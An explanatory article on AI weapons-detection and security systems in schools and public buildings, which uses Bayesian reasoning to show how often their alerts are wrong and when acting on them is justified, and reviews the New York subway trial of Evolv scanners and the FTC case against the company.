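# How autonomous security systems in schools and public buildings should act under uncertain threats

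## What these systems are and what they decide

Schools, hospitals, transit stations and stadiums increasingly rely on walk-through weapons scanners, software that searches security-camera footage for guns, and microphones that pick up gunshots. These systems warn people when software infers a threat. A few American schools have added drones that can spray or ram an attacker. The U.S. industry grew quickly after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, it may now be worth up to $4 billion.

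People often call these systems autonomous, and software does nearly all the watching, but a person still almost always decides how to respond to an alert. A guard might open a bag, for example, or a principal might phone the police. An alert is a message from a detection system that a weapon, a gunshot or another threat may be present. An orange box over a student's backpack on a school scanner's screen is an alert, whether the backpack holds a pistol or a laptop.

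### The equipment

Walk-through scanners at entrances search for weapons carried under clothes or in bags. The Evolv Express, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields, and its software sorts objects by material, size and shape. One Evolv sensor can cost tens of thousands of dollars, Undark reports, while an ordinary metal detector costs at most about $10,000.

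Gun-detection software runs on a building's existing camera system. The main suppliers are ZeroEyes, Omnilert and VOLT AI, and districts pay per camera. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) gives yearly prices of $385 per video stream for VOLT AI and $500 for Omnilert. The software can detect a gun only after someone has taken it out, and only if it is in a camera's view.

Gunshot detectors are microphones with software that classifies loud sounds. Outdoor networks spread microphones over several blocks and locate a shot by comparing when the sound reached each one. Indoor detectors sit in hallways and rooms. Some schools have also put listening devices in bathrooms. Motorola, which makes the devices, says they flag sounds such as gunshots and calls for help. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a student who broke into his school's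 device and could make it send fake gunshot alerts. Motorola has since fixed the flaw.

A panic button relies on a person to detect the threat. Florida's Alyssa's Law, named after a 14-year-old who died in the Parkland school shooting, requires public schools to have a silent alarm linked directly to the police. Twelve other states have passed their own versions, according to Von Quednow's *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*.

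Patrol robots carry cameras around a site. Santa Fe High School in New Mexico has piloted a 400-pound wheeled robot that sends 360-degree video to the school's security team, according to Digital Trends' *Security robots could be coming to a school near you*. Suppliers have begun to combine different types of security system. The trade magazine SDM reported that ZeroEyes and the robotics firm Asylon are partnering to run gun detection on video from drones and robot dogs.

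A few products can also use force. *High School Testing State-of-the-Art Security Measures* (Holden, 2015) describes an Indiana high school with smoke cannons in its ceilings, which police could set off to blind an intruder. Deep Sentinel's remote guards can release pepper spray inside a client's business in a two-step process, according to the company's product page, *When Criminals Get Nasty, Get Revenge*. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, sells the school drones under the name Campus Guardian Angel.

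### One alert, from sensor to force

Suppose a student stands in a hallway holding something dark and L-shaped, in view of a camera that runs gun-detection software. The software examines each frame of the video and labels the objects in it, such as a person, a dog or a possible gun. It scores each possible gun by how closely the object resembles the guns in its training images. The supplier or the school chooses the score at which the software passes an image on. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the student has a gun, because the score does not reflect how rarely students carry guns.

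An image that exceeds the setting goes to human review, meaning a person checks the alert before anyone acts on it. At VOLT AI, for example, a trained employee watches a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment and decides whether to warn the school or the police. ZeroEyes sends images to its own operations center. Omnilert lets districts have their own staff check alerts. At a walk-through scanner, whoever staffs the door usually reviews the alert by searching the person's bag.

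People who review camera alerts can reject a false alarm, such as a toy gun, but they can't catch a real gun that the software missed. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its review center stay blank until the software identifies a gun, and that its staff see no live video.

If the reviewer confirms the gun, software sends the message to the police. Undark reports a claim that everything from capturing the image to sending officers takes under five seconds. People take over after dispatch, and they do not always wait for the review. In October 2025, in Baltimore County, Maryland, Omnilert's software flagged a student's bag of chips as a possible gun. Ray and Boitey write that a school resource officer (a police officer stationed at a school) looked at the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police. Officers pointed guns at the 16-year-old and handcuffed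 him.

People also decide whether to use force, the last step. Usually they are police officers on the scene, but in schools with drones they may be pilots hundreds of miles away. A machine is remotely piloted when a person steers it from a distance, as when a pilot in Austin flies a drone down a Florida hallway by watching its video feed. It is autonomous when software chooses the action. The school drones are remotely piloted, and one of the company's founders told AFP that AI does not operate them (Dawn, *Drones to fight school shooters?*, 2026). A staff member presses an emergency button to notify the pilots, and gun-detection software does not launch the drones (Blad, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, 2026).

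The pilots may then use less-lethal force, which is meant to stop a person without killing but can still injure or kill. Examples are pepper spray and ramming a gunman with a two-pound drone, which may kill him if he falls down a staircase. Escalation means moving from a milder response to a more forceful one. The Washington Times (2025) reported the company's order of escalation as a spoken command to drop the gun, then sirens, pepper balls, flash bangs and finally ramming. Only a sworn school district officer may authorize force.

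Some machines use force without a human decision. MuST-3D, developed with US Army funding, tracks intruders, estimates how great a threat they pose and, in its automatic mode, directs bright light or loud sound at them, according to its developer, CRG (2023). CRG names no site that uses it. Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera* describes a promotional video in which the camera gives an intruder a five-second countdown and then automatically fires a paintball at his chest. There appears to be no public account of a school, hospital or station where software decides on force. *Line of Sight*, a homeland-security thesis, treats the lack of an automated system against active shooters as a gap and proposes autonomous responses to fill it. Such a system could still be in use without public notice. No federal agency tracks even the use of AI weapon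 detection in schools, according to Blad (2026) in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*.

### How to describe a wrong alert

A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no threat. The school district in Robinson, Texas, had one over a theater prop sword and another over a color guard rifle.

The other measures are easiest to see in an invented example, in which a school's scanner examines 100,000 entries in a year and the person has a gun in 10 of them. The base rate, meaning how common real threats are among everything the system examines, is 1 in 10,000. The scanner alerts on 8 of the 10 guns, so its detection rate, the share of real weapons or gunshots that set off an alert, is 80 percent. It also alerts on 1,000 of the 99,990 entries without a gun, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless people, images or sounds that set off an alert, is about 1 percent.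 Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 8 out of 1,008, or less than 1 percent. More than 99 percent of the scanner's alerts would therefore be wrong, despite its respectable detection rate and low false positive rate.

A threshold is the probability of a real threat above which people or software take a given action. A school might open a bag when the chance of a gun is above 1 in 200 and lock every classroom door only when it is above 1 in 4. With the invented scanner, an alert alone puts the chance of a gun at about 1 in 126, which is high enough for the bag search but far too low for the lockdown.

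A school can measure how often a system's alerts are correct in its own building through silent running, which means recording the alerts without acting on them. For example, a district might switch on camera software in August, tell staff not to respond to its alerts, and in December count how many showed a real gun.

### How many buildings use them, and who wants to require them

Nobody has a full count of these systems. Evolv says its scanners screen 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings. At that volume, each percentage point of false positive rate would mean roughly 8,500 harmless people flagged every day. Omnilert says its software runs in more than 600 schools. Daily metal detector checks are uncommon. In the 2021–22 school year, the latest with federal data, 6.2 percent of high schools and 4.2 percent of middle schools reported them. Outside schools, the transit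 agency for the Las Vegas area has put ZeroEyes in all its transit centers, the first American agency to do so.

Drones are still rare. In July, ABC7's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) reported that at least nine schools were getting them. The first are in Colorado, Florida and Georgia, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026). When Blad reported on them in May, nobody had used one in a real shooting.

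Lawmakers in at least three states, Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island, have proposed requiring weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools. Georgia's bill went furthest. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1023* (2026) would have required detection at the main entrances of every permanent school building from July 1, 2027, exempting locked, alarmed doors not meant for everyday student use. The House passed it 151 to 11 (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Georgia bills*), but the Senate tabled it on March 31 (LegiList, *HB 1023*, 2026).

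Under the bill, any technology that finds weapons by "electronic, visual, or analytical means" would meet the mandate, so a district could comply with metal detectors or with AI scanners. The bill sets no minimum detection rate, no limit on false alarms, and no rule for what staff should do after an alert.

The senators instead worried about campuses with several buildings, the bill's sponsor, Chuck Efstration, told a reporter for WSB-TV's *Apalachee families share message of support, call to action* (2026). He spoke in August, days after a shooting at Warner Robins High School, when families from Apalachee High School, where four people died in a 2024 shooting, were again calling for a mandate. WSB-TV had reported in February that the bill would make Georgia the first state with such a requirement. Some districts are buying detectors without a mandate. Efstration estimates that about 40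 of the state's 180 school systems already have detection, and in September Peach County planned to install detectors within six weeks, according to Sheffield (2026), in *Peach County schools to install weapons detectors within 6 weeks*.

### The two errors

The system and the people around it can act against a harmless person, as officers did in Baltimore County, or miss an armed one. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired 10 shots in 17 seconds, killed a 16-year-old student and then shot himself. Omnilert's software was running in the school, but the gun never came into view of a connected camera. In 2022, an Evolv scanner in Utica, New York, missed a hunting knife in a student's backpack, and police say he later attacked a classmate with it.

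Adjusting the equipment reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The safety consultant Kenneth Trump told Blad that school leaders can turn down a scanner's sensitivity to get fewer false alarms over notebooks and water bottles, but then they risk missing guns and knives. More information, such as a second camera angle, a look inside the bag, or a call to the nearest classroom, can reduce both errors at once, but it takes time to get.

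Schools have little time to screen each student at the door because hundreds arrive at once. When a teenager shot two students at a high school in Newport News, Virginia, in 2021, the school had metal detectors, but they were off. Administrators told CNN that they used the detectors only for random checks because daily screening caused delays and bottlenecks.

During an attack there is far less time. Justin Marston, a co-founder of the drone company, puts the wait for police at five to eight minutes. He has an obvious interest in a long estimate, and deputies reached a Denver-area school within two minutes in 2019, but even two minutes would have been far too long at Antioch. Suppliers therefore compete on speed. VOLT AI wants its reviewers to reach a "split-second decision," and the drone pilots aim to reach an attacker within 15 seconds (Roebuck, 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*).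 In those 15 seconds someone also has to work out where the attacker is. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their alert buttons at once, and that the attacker may have moved to another part of the building by the time anyone pins down the location.

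## How often an alert is wrong, and when acting on it is justified

How people should respond to an alert depends on how likely it is to be correct. That probability is the system's precision, and it follows from the base rate (b), the detection rate (d) and the false positive rate (f). Of everyone a scanner examines, a share b × d have a gun and set off an alert. A share (1 − b) × f have no gun and set one off anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

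precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

A hypothetical school scans 1,000 students on each of 180 days, or 180,000 scans a year, and students bring in a gun twice a year. The scanner detects 90 percent of guns and wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless entries, about the rate New York police recorded when they tried a scanner in the subway in 2024. Each year the school gets about 7,200 false alarms, or 40 every school day, and on average 1.8 correct alerts, so about 1 alert in 4,000 is correct. A guard who opened every flagged bag would find a gun roughly once in 100 school days.

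A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the scanner detected every gun, only 1 alert in 3,600 would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 4 percent to 1 percent would help far more, and about 1 alert in 1,000 would then be correct.

The same calculation is easier in odds, meaning the chance of a gun divided by the chance of no gun. An alert multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For the invented scanner, this is 0.90 / 0.04, or 22.5. The odds of a gun are about 1 to 90,000 before the alert and 1 to 4,000 after it.

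Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, used this form to examine the scores American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. If 1 percent of defendants would do so, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. In the invented school, guns are about 900 times rarer than that, so the scanner would need a ratio of about 90,000 for its alerts to be right half the time. If it detected 90 percent of guns, it could wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless entries. Axelsson (1999) found that software for detecting break-ins to computer networks needs a false alarm rate of the same order of magnitude, and thought that rate might be unattainable.

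Even a scanner that good would sometimes flag a harmless student. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless people as 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the chance of a false alarm for each person. If f is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 180,000 scans is 83 percent.

Suppliers cannot solve the problem by rescaling the software's scores. Rescaling can make a score of 0.9 mean a 90 percent chance of a gun, which would help a reviewer. But if it keeps the scores in the same order, a laptop that scored higher than a pistol will still score higher, and Pollanen's 2026 paper proves that the likelihood ratio at each cutoff stays the same.

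### How rare guns are

The school in this example has more guns than schools usually report. The National Center for Education Statistics counted 4,955 students who had firearms at American public schools in 2021–22, or 10 per 100,000. For a school of 1,000 students, that is one every ten years. At that rate, only about 1 in 80,000 of the example scanner's alerts would be correct.

The true figure is higher, because NCES counts only the guns that schools found and reported. The Trace's *How often do kids bring guns to school?* (2026) cites an investigation that found state officials did not enforce the reporting rules. The federal numbers also look erratic. Illinois reported 5 students in 2013–14 and 184 the next year, probably because reporting changed. News reports are no more complete. According to the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA), The Washington Post found reports of just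 over 1,150 guns seized at schools in 2022–23, less than a quarter of the federal count for the year before.

The 2021–22 count is also the latest, and that year was unusually bad. The Trace found that the rate of students caught with guns had returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2024 and 2025, and the administration has since cut NCES to five employees. A district therefore has to work with a range. It could use the federal rate as the lower limit and, say, 20 times that rate, as in the invented school, as the upper limit. It should also look up its own state's rate, since the 2021–22 rates ran from 1 per 100,000 students in New Jersey to 38 in the District of Columbia.

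The base rate also depends on what the school counts as a threat. In a 2021 survey, 3 percent of students in grades 9 to 12 said they had carried a weapon of some kind on school property in the previous 30 days, according to the Education Department's Institute of Education Sciences. In a high school of 1,000, that is 30 students over about 20 school days, so at least 1 entry in 670 would involve a weapon. With the same detection and false positive rates, about 1 alert in 30 would be correct. A supplier that counts pocketknives as correct alerts can report a precision more than 100 times higher than one that counts only guns.

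### The 2016 camera study

Camera software makes far more than 180,000 checks a year, because every frame of video is a new chance for a false alarm. An early experiment in Krakow shows that a rate can look excellent and still be useless in practice. *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image* (Grega, Matiolański and colleagues, 2016) describes software that looked for pistols in indoor security video. The software picked out moving objects, traced their edges, used a small neural network to find pistol-like shapes, and compared those shapes with a generic pistol. It raised an alert only if the shape stayed in roughly the same place for several frames.

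The researchers tested the software on two films of an actor. In one he had a pistol, and the software detected it in 95 percent of the frames that showed it. In the other he was empty-handed or held an everyday object such as a bag or a folded umbrella. The software correctly found no pistol in 99.32 percent of this film's 7,920 frames, a measure called specificity. The remaining 0.68 percent came to about 50 false positives in less than six minutes of video. Grega and colleagues judged the system unusable because the person watching the alerts would be overwhelmed and start to ignore them.

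They then made the software require a shape to persist for longer. The false positives in the gun-free film fell to zero, but the software now detected the pistol in only 36 percent of frames. It does not need to recognize the gun in every frame, since someone who holds one up for five seconds appears in more than 100. However, six minutes of film with one actor is a tiny sample next to a school year, and a district would need far more to establish that the false-positive rate is low.

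Detectors have improved a great deal since then. The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2 percent of the weapons in a set of 2,191 new images, and 94.3 percent of its detections were correct. But four-fifths of those images showed a weapon, while almost no image from a school hallway does, so the 94.3 percent would not hold there. With four armed people for every harmless one, 98.9 percent of the alerts from the invented school's scanner would be correct, compared with 0.025 percent at the school's door. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for the false positive rate on ordinary footage and work out what share of alerts would be correct in their own building.

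### The rule for acting

Staff may be right to act on an alert even when its precision is low. It may be sensible to open 4,000 bags to find one gun, though it would be terrible to point rifles at 4,000 students. The right response depends on how the harm of acting on a harmless person (F) compares with the harm that the action prevents when the threat is real, beyond what the next milder response would prevent (M).

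Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Acting does harm F with probability 1 − p, and averts harm M with probability p. Acting is therefore better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Solving for p gives the threshold:

act if p > F / (F + M)

John Kaplan derived a version of this rule for criminal verdicts in 1968, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* explains. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the rule to medicine in 1975 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with B in place of M and H in place of F.

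Both M and F are differences between two courses of action, so any harm that acting does when the threat is real reduces M. For example, armed police who confront a student with a gun may shoot him even though he would never have fired it. If acting does more harm than good even against a real threat, M is negative and no probability of a threat justifies acting.

The table applies the rule to three actions. The harm values are invented, and one point is the harm to a harmless student who is embarrassed and delayed for a minute while a guard opens their bag. The last two columns show the threshold when both guesses are off by a factor of two in the same direction.

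| Action | Next milder response | F | M | Threshold | F doubled, M halved | F halved, M doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look again, by opening the bag | Wave the student through | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Send armed police | Staff keep the student in sight and look again | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Use less-lethal force | Order the person to drop the gun while police are on the way | 30,000 | 10,000 | 75% | 92% | 43% |

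In the invented school, 1 alert in 4,000 is correct. That justifies opening the bag at the original values of F and M, but not if F is twice as high and M half as large. At the federal base rate, 1 alert in 80,000 is correct, and opening the bag isn't justified in any of the three versions. So even routine bag searches are not an obvious choice, though this calculation leaves out the guns that students leave at home because they expect a search. Almost any alert justifies a second look at a camera image, because it takes a reviewer a few seconds and doesn't burden the harmless person.

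The scanner's alert alone does not come close to justifying sending armed police. The probability of a real threat would have to be 800 times higher to reach 20 percent, and it is far below even 6 percent.

When the decision is whether to use force, p has to be the probability that the person is about to attack, which is much lower than the probability that the person has a gun. The Institute of Education Sciences counted 4 active shooter incidents at elementary and secondary schools in 2022, and 50 from 2000 through 2022. Schools caught 4,955 students with firearms in one year. Almost none of them planned to open fire that day, so even a perfect gun detector would be little help in deciding whether to use force.

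Once someone has started shooting, force might save a life, and M could be 270,000 points instead of 10,000. With F still at 30,000, the threshold drops from 75 percent to 10 percent. Taken literally, this would let a drone pilot ram someone who is probably a fleeing student or a teacher. Most people would reject that, and the formula can be adjusted to reflect their objection. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for decision-makers who mind the harms of treatment more than the harms of the disease. If a district counts an injury it inflicts on a harmless person ten times as heavily as one it fails to prevent, F becomes 300,000 and the threshold rises to 53 percent.

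Courts go further in that direction. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that a false conviction is always worse than a false acquittal, which keeps the threshold for conviction above one-half. If it is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent. But a judge has months to decide, and an acquittal does not usually leave an attack in progress. Doctors accept much lower thresholds when waiting is dangerous. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, whereas they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

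### When a check is worth the delay

Staff can often check an alert before deciding whether to act, by taking half a minute to look at another camera or phone a classroom. The check is worth the delay only if the result could change what they do next.

Suppose a school is deciding whether to send armed police, with F at 1,000 and M at 4,000 as in the table. A reviewer can check the alert. She confirms 90 percent of real guns and wrongly confirms 5 percent of harmless objects, and the delay carries a 200-point penalty if the gun is real.

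A 10 percent chance of a gun is below the threshold, so without a check the school should not send police. The average loss from that decision is 10 percent of 4,000, or 400 points. With the check, the average loss is 600 points if there is a gun (400 because she misses one in ten and 200 for the delay) and 50 if the object is harmless. Weighted by their probabilities, these add up to 105 points, which is 295 fewer than without the check.

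If the chance is 1 in 1,000, her confirmation raises it to only 1.8 percent. The school would not send police either way, so the check doesn't help with this decision. If the chance is 95 percent, her rejection lowers it to 67 percent, and the school would still send police, so the check only delays them.

With these numbers, the check is worthwhile when the chance of a gun is between about 1.4 and 61 percent. If someone may already be shooting, and the delay counts as 2,000 points of harm instead of 200, the range narrows to between 3 and 28 percent. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to test a patient before treatment, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the threshold approach to clinics in rural Burkina Faso.

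The school can also ask police to drive toward the building while the reviewer checks the alert, and call them off if she sees an umbrella. This removes most of the harm from the delay, but only if the officers get the message calling them off.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, and opening a bag gives very strong evidence. If a guard recognizes 99 percent of guns and mistakes a harmless object, such as a realistic replica, for a gun in 1 of every 10,000 bags without one, the ratio is 9,900. If he believes he has found a gun after an alert from the invented scanner, the odds that he is right rise from 1 in 4,000 to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71 percent. That is high enough to justify sending police, given the costs in the table.

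Weaker evidence can add up too. Suppose a camera alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a real gun. The reviewer, who confirms 90 percent of real guns and 5 percent of false alerts, confirms this one, which multiplies the odds by 18. A teacher near the camera, who knows nothing about the alert, then phones the office to report a gun. Such a call is 50 times as likely when there is a gun as when there isn't. Together, the confirmation and the call multiply the original odds by 900, which raises the chance of a gun to about 47 percent.

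This multiplication is correct only if the mistakes are independent, so that a harmless object that fools the software is no more likely than any other to fool the reviewer. That is unlikely when she looks at the same image, because the software has already picked out the harmless objects that look most like guns, such as a dark umbrella at a certain angle. She might wrongly confirm 5 percent of ordinary harmless images but half of the ones the software flags. Her confirmation would then multiply the odds of a gun by 1.8 instead of 18, and the chance of a gun after the teacher's call would be about 8 percent instead of 47. At that probability and the table's costs, police should not go in with guns drawn.

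According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two medical tests tend to agree, the accuracy of one depends on the result of the other. Simply multiplying the probabilities for dependent tests leads to wrong conclusions, according to *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis*. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* estimated the dependence for all 36 pairs of nine rapid COVID tests. A school could do something similar during silent running by showing its reviewers flagged images that turned out to be harmless and counting how many they confirm as threats.

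Repeated frames from one camera have the same weakness. If an umbrella looks like a rifle in one frame, it will probably look like one in the next, so 20 frames in a row are much weaker evidence than 20 independent observations. A view from the other end of the hallway is better evidence, as is a sound or a witness who hasn't been told what to expect. If the office phones a teacher and says that a camera has detected a gun outside her room, her answer is no longer independent. Even independent sources can still agree on a false alarm, because some harmless objects, such as a starting pistol at a track meet, both look and sound like a gun.

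Requiring two checks to agree also means missing more real guns. If the software and the reviewer each detect 90 percent of guns, and their misses are independent, both will detect a given gun 81 percent of the time.

### Can these harms go on one scale?

The threshold rule puts a student's embarrassment, an injury and a death on a single scale, and many people would say that no such scale exists. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Kaplan point out that his formula needs numerical values for outcomes and comparisons between different people's losses. In a school, the student whom officers handcuff by mistake and the student whom a gunman might kill are usually different people, and neither agreed to the trade-off.

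Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. A school board might feel the same about choosing between a policy that leads to a few armed confrontations with harmless students each year and one that slightly raises the risk of a shooting. Even if the first policy led to one fewer confrontation, the choice may not be any clearer.

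Some philosophers reply that such cases are merely vague, and that one option may be better even though our concepts are too imprecise for us to tell which. Ruth Chang argues that the options can be "on a par," meaning comparable without being equal, but the board cannot get a number from either view.

But the board must still tell its staff what to do, and any fixed threshold implies a ratio between the harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent, which means he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a 5 percent threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. In general, the ratio of M to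 F is (1 − t) / t, where t is the threshold. If the invented school sent armed police after every scanner alert, it would be treating the extra protection they give against one real gun as worth at least 4,000 armed confrontations with harmless students, a ratio the board might never choose if it saw it.

This reply shows that a school cannot avoid comparing the harms, though it does not prove that they are comparable, and a rule adopted out of habit or fear of a lawsuit may not reflect anyone's values. The board does not need an exact ratio. If its members agree only that M is between 1 and 100 times F for sending police, the threshold is between 50 percent and 1 percent. The scanner's alert, at 0.025 percent, is below that range, and the guard's discovery of a gun in the bag, at 71 percent, is above it, so the members have to argue only about the cases in between.

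Errors in the base rate matter most when an alert falls close to the threshold for acting. In Günther's example, a judge who starts with a 13 percent belief in guilt ends at 91 percent and convicts, while one who starts at 12 percent ends at 84 percent and acquits. Nobody knows the rate of guns in a particular school nearly that precisely. For an alert near the threshold, a second camera angle or a call to the classroom will usually help more than a better estimate of the harm from a wrong decision.

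## Weapon scanners at the entrance

A scanner at a school's door checks every student every morning. In a school of 1,000, each additional percentage point in the false positive rate means about 10 more bags to open each day. Makers of the newest scanners say their software keeps this rate low without letting weapons through. The most useful public evidence on this claim comes from a month-long trial in the New York subway and a federal case against Evolv.

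### How they differ from metal detectors

An ordinary walk-through metal detector creates a changing magnetic field between two panels. The field makes small electric currents flow in any metal that passes through, and coils in the panels pick up the weak magnetic field those currents produce. The detector sounds an alarm when this signal is stronger than a set level, whether it comes from a pistol or a large bunch of keys.

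Scanners such as the Evolv Express rely on the same effect, but their software also estimates an object's size, shape and material. It can do this because steel, which is magnetic, disturbs the field differently from aluminum, and thick metal differently from thin. The scanner alerts if the result resembles a weapon, so in principle people can keep their keys and phones in their pockets. The screen also shows staff where to search. Traditional detectors "just beep," the security director of the Niagara Falls schools complained in Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*.

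Both machines detect only metal, so a ceramic knife would get past either. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, called the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction" in its 2024 complaint against Evolv, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF. The FTC's reasons were that the scanner detects only metal and that harmless metal objects can set it off. Chromebooks and three-ring binders often do.

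The sensitivity setting determines how closely an object must resemble a weapon to trigger an alert, so raising it catches more small knives and guns but also flags more binders. Don Maye of IPVM, a security industry research group, told Cera and Koppelman that Evolv had promised weapon-free zones but was creating "metal free zones."

Customers can change the setting, according to NBC Chicago. A scanner's detection rate and false positive rate therefore depend on the setting. An advertisement that took its detection rate from the high setting and its false positive rate from the low one would overstate the scanner's performance, because no setting achieves both rates.

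The scanner's setting also affects how many guards a school needs. Suppose 1,000 students arrive within half an hour and each search takes a minute. If the scanner flags 5 percent of them, two guards can keep up. If it flags 50 percent, the school needs 17 guards to avoid a long line outside.

### The New York subway trial

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations in a free 30-day trial. City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* reported that police released a brief statement two months after the trial ended. According to the statement, officers did 2,749 scans, with 118 false positives, and recovered 12 knives and no guns.

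If each knife came from a different rider, the police found no weapon on 2,737 riders, and the scanner flagged 118 of them, a false positive rate of 4.3 percent. If every knife also set off an alert, 12 of the 130 alerts were correct, so the precision was about 9 percent for all weapons and zero for guns alone.

The scanner in the hypothetical school had nearly the same false positive rate as the police scanner, but its precision was only 0.025 percent because only guns counted as correct alerts. The police also counted knives, which at least 1 in 230 riders carried.

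The trial does not show the scanner's detection rate because the police did not report searching anyone it let through, which leaves the number of missed weapons unknown. The scanner detected 12 knives, so its detection rate would be 92 percent if it missed one and 50 percent if it missed 12.

The absence of guns is just as hard to interpret. If the scanner had been catching a gun on 1 rider in 900, the chance of finding none in 2,749 scans would have been less than 5 percent, so the true rate of catches was probably lower. That could be because few riders had guns, because riders with guns saw the scanner and used another entrance, or because the scanner missed them.

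The trial was also small, with as many scans as a high school of 1,000 students does in three days. Evolv's chief executive at the time had said the subway was not a good place for the scanners, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*.

### The federal case against Evolv

On November 26, 2024, the FTC filed its complaint against Evolv together with a settlement. The agency alleged that the company had made false or unsupported claims that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The other claims it challenged were that the scanner was faster and more accurate than a metal detector, raised fewer false alarms and cut labor costs by 70 percent.

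The complaint's central charge, as summarized in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), was that the Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, and that its false positive rate rose as high as 50 percent at higher settings. The company had promised customers they could avoid this trade-off.

The complaint's example was the October 2022 stabbing in Utica, New York, in which the scanner at Proctor High School reportedly missed a seven-inch knife. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The rate had apparently been about 25 percent at the setting that missed the knife. The victim sued Evolv the following year, alleging that the company had misrepresented its technology (Louisville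 Public Media, 2023).

In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. The company warned customers that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised them to add conveyor belts and other ways to divert harmless items by hand, which, according to the complaint, made the system more like a cheaper metal detector. The FTC's press release describes the new setting as a way to reduce false alarms, but that must be a mistake, since greater sensitivity increases them.

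The complaint's other count concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which researches stadium security. Evolv had advertised the center as a "fully independent third party." Ferguson writes that, according to the complaint, Evolv helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences.

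In 2022, the BBC obtained a private version of the report, which includes detection rates that the subway trial could not provide. According to the consumer group Truth in Advertising, the scanner missed large knives 42 percent of the time and certain pistols 8 percent of the time. Schools that saw only the advertised version learned much less about the scanner. The testers recommended "full-transparency to potential customers."

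### What the order requires

A federal magistrate judge signed the order on December 5, 2024. Under its text, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about weapons detection, false alarms, screening speed, labor costs or test results only if they are not misleading and it already has reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. EFF describes the order as forbidding Evolv to advertise its scanners' accuracy, but the text does not forbid this. Evolv must also keep copies of its advertisements and of customer complaints.

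The order also gave some schools 60 days to decide whether to cancel their contracts. Schools qualified if they had signed between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after installing their first ones. Cera and Koppelman report that the customers who could cancel accounted for only about 4 percent of Evolv's annual recurring revenue.

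There was no fine. Schools that canceled stopped owing future fees but got no money back. Ferguson explains that the FTC used a provision that a 2021 Supreme Court decision limits to orders about present and future conduct.

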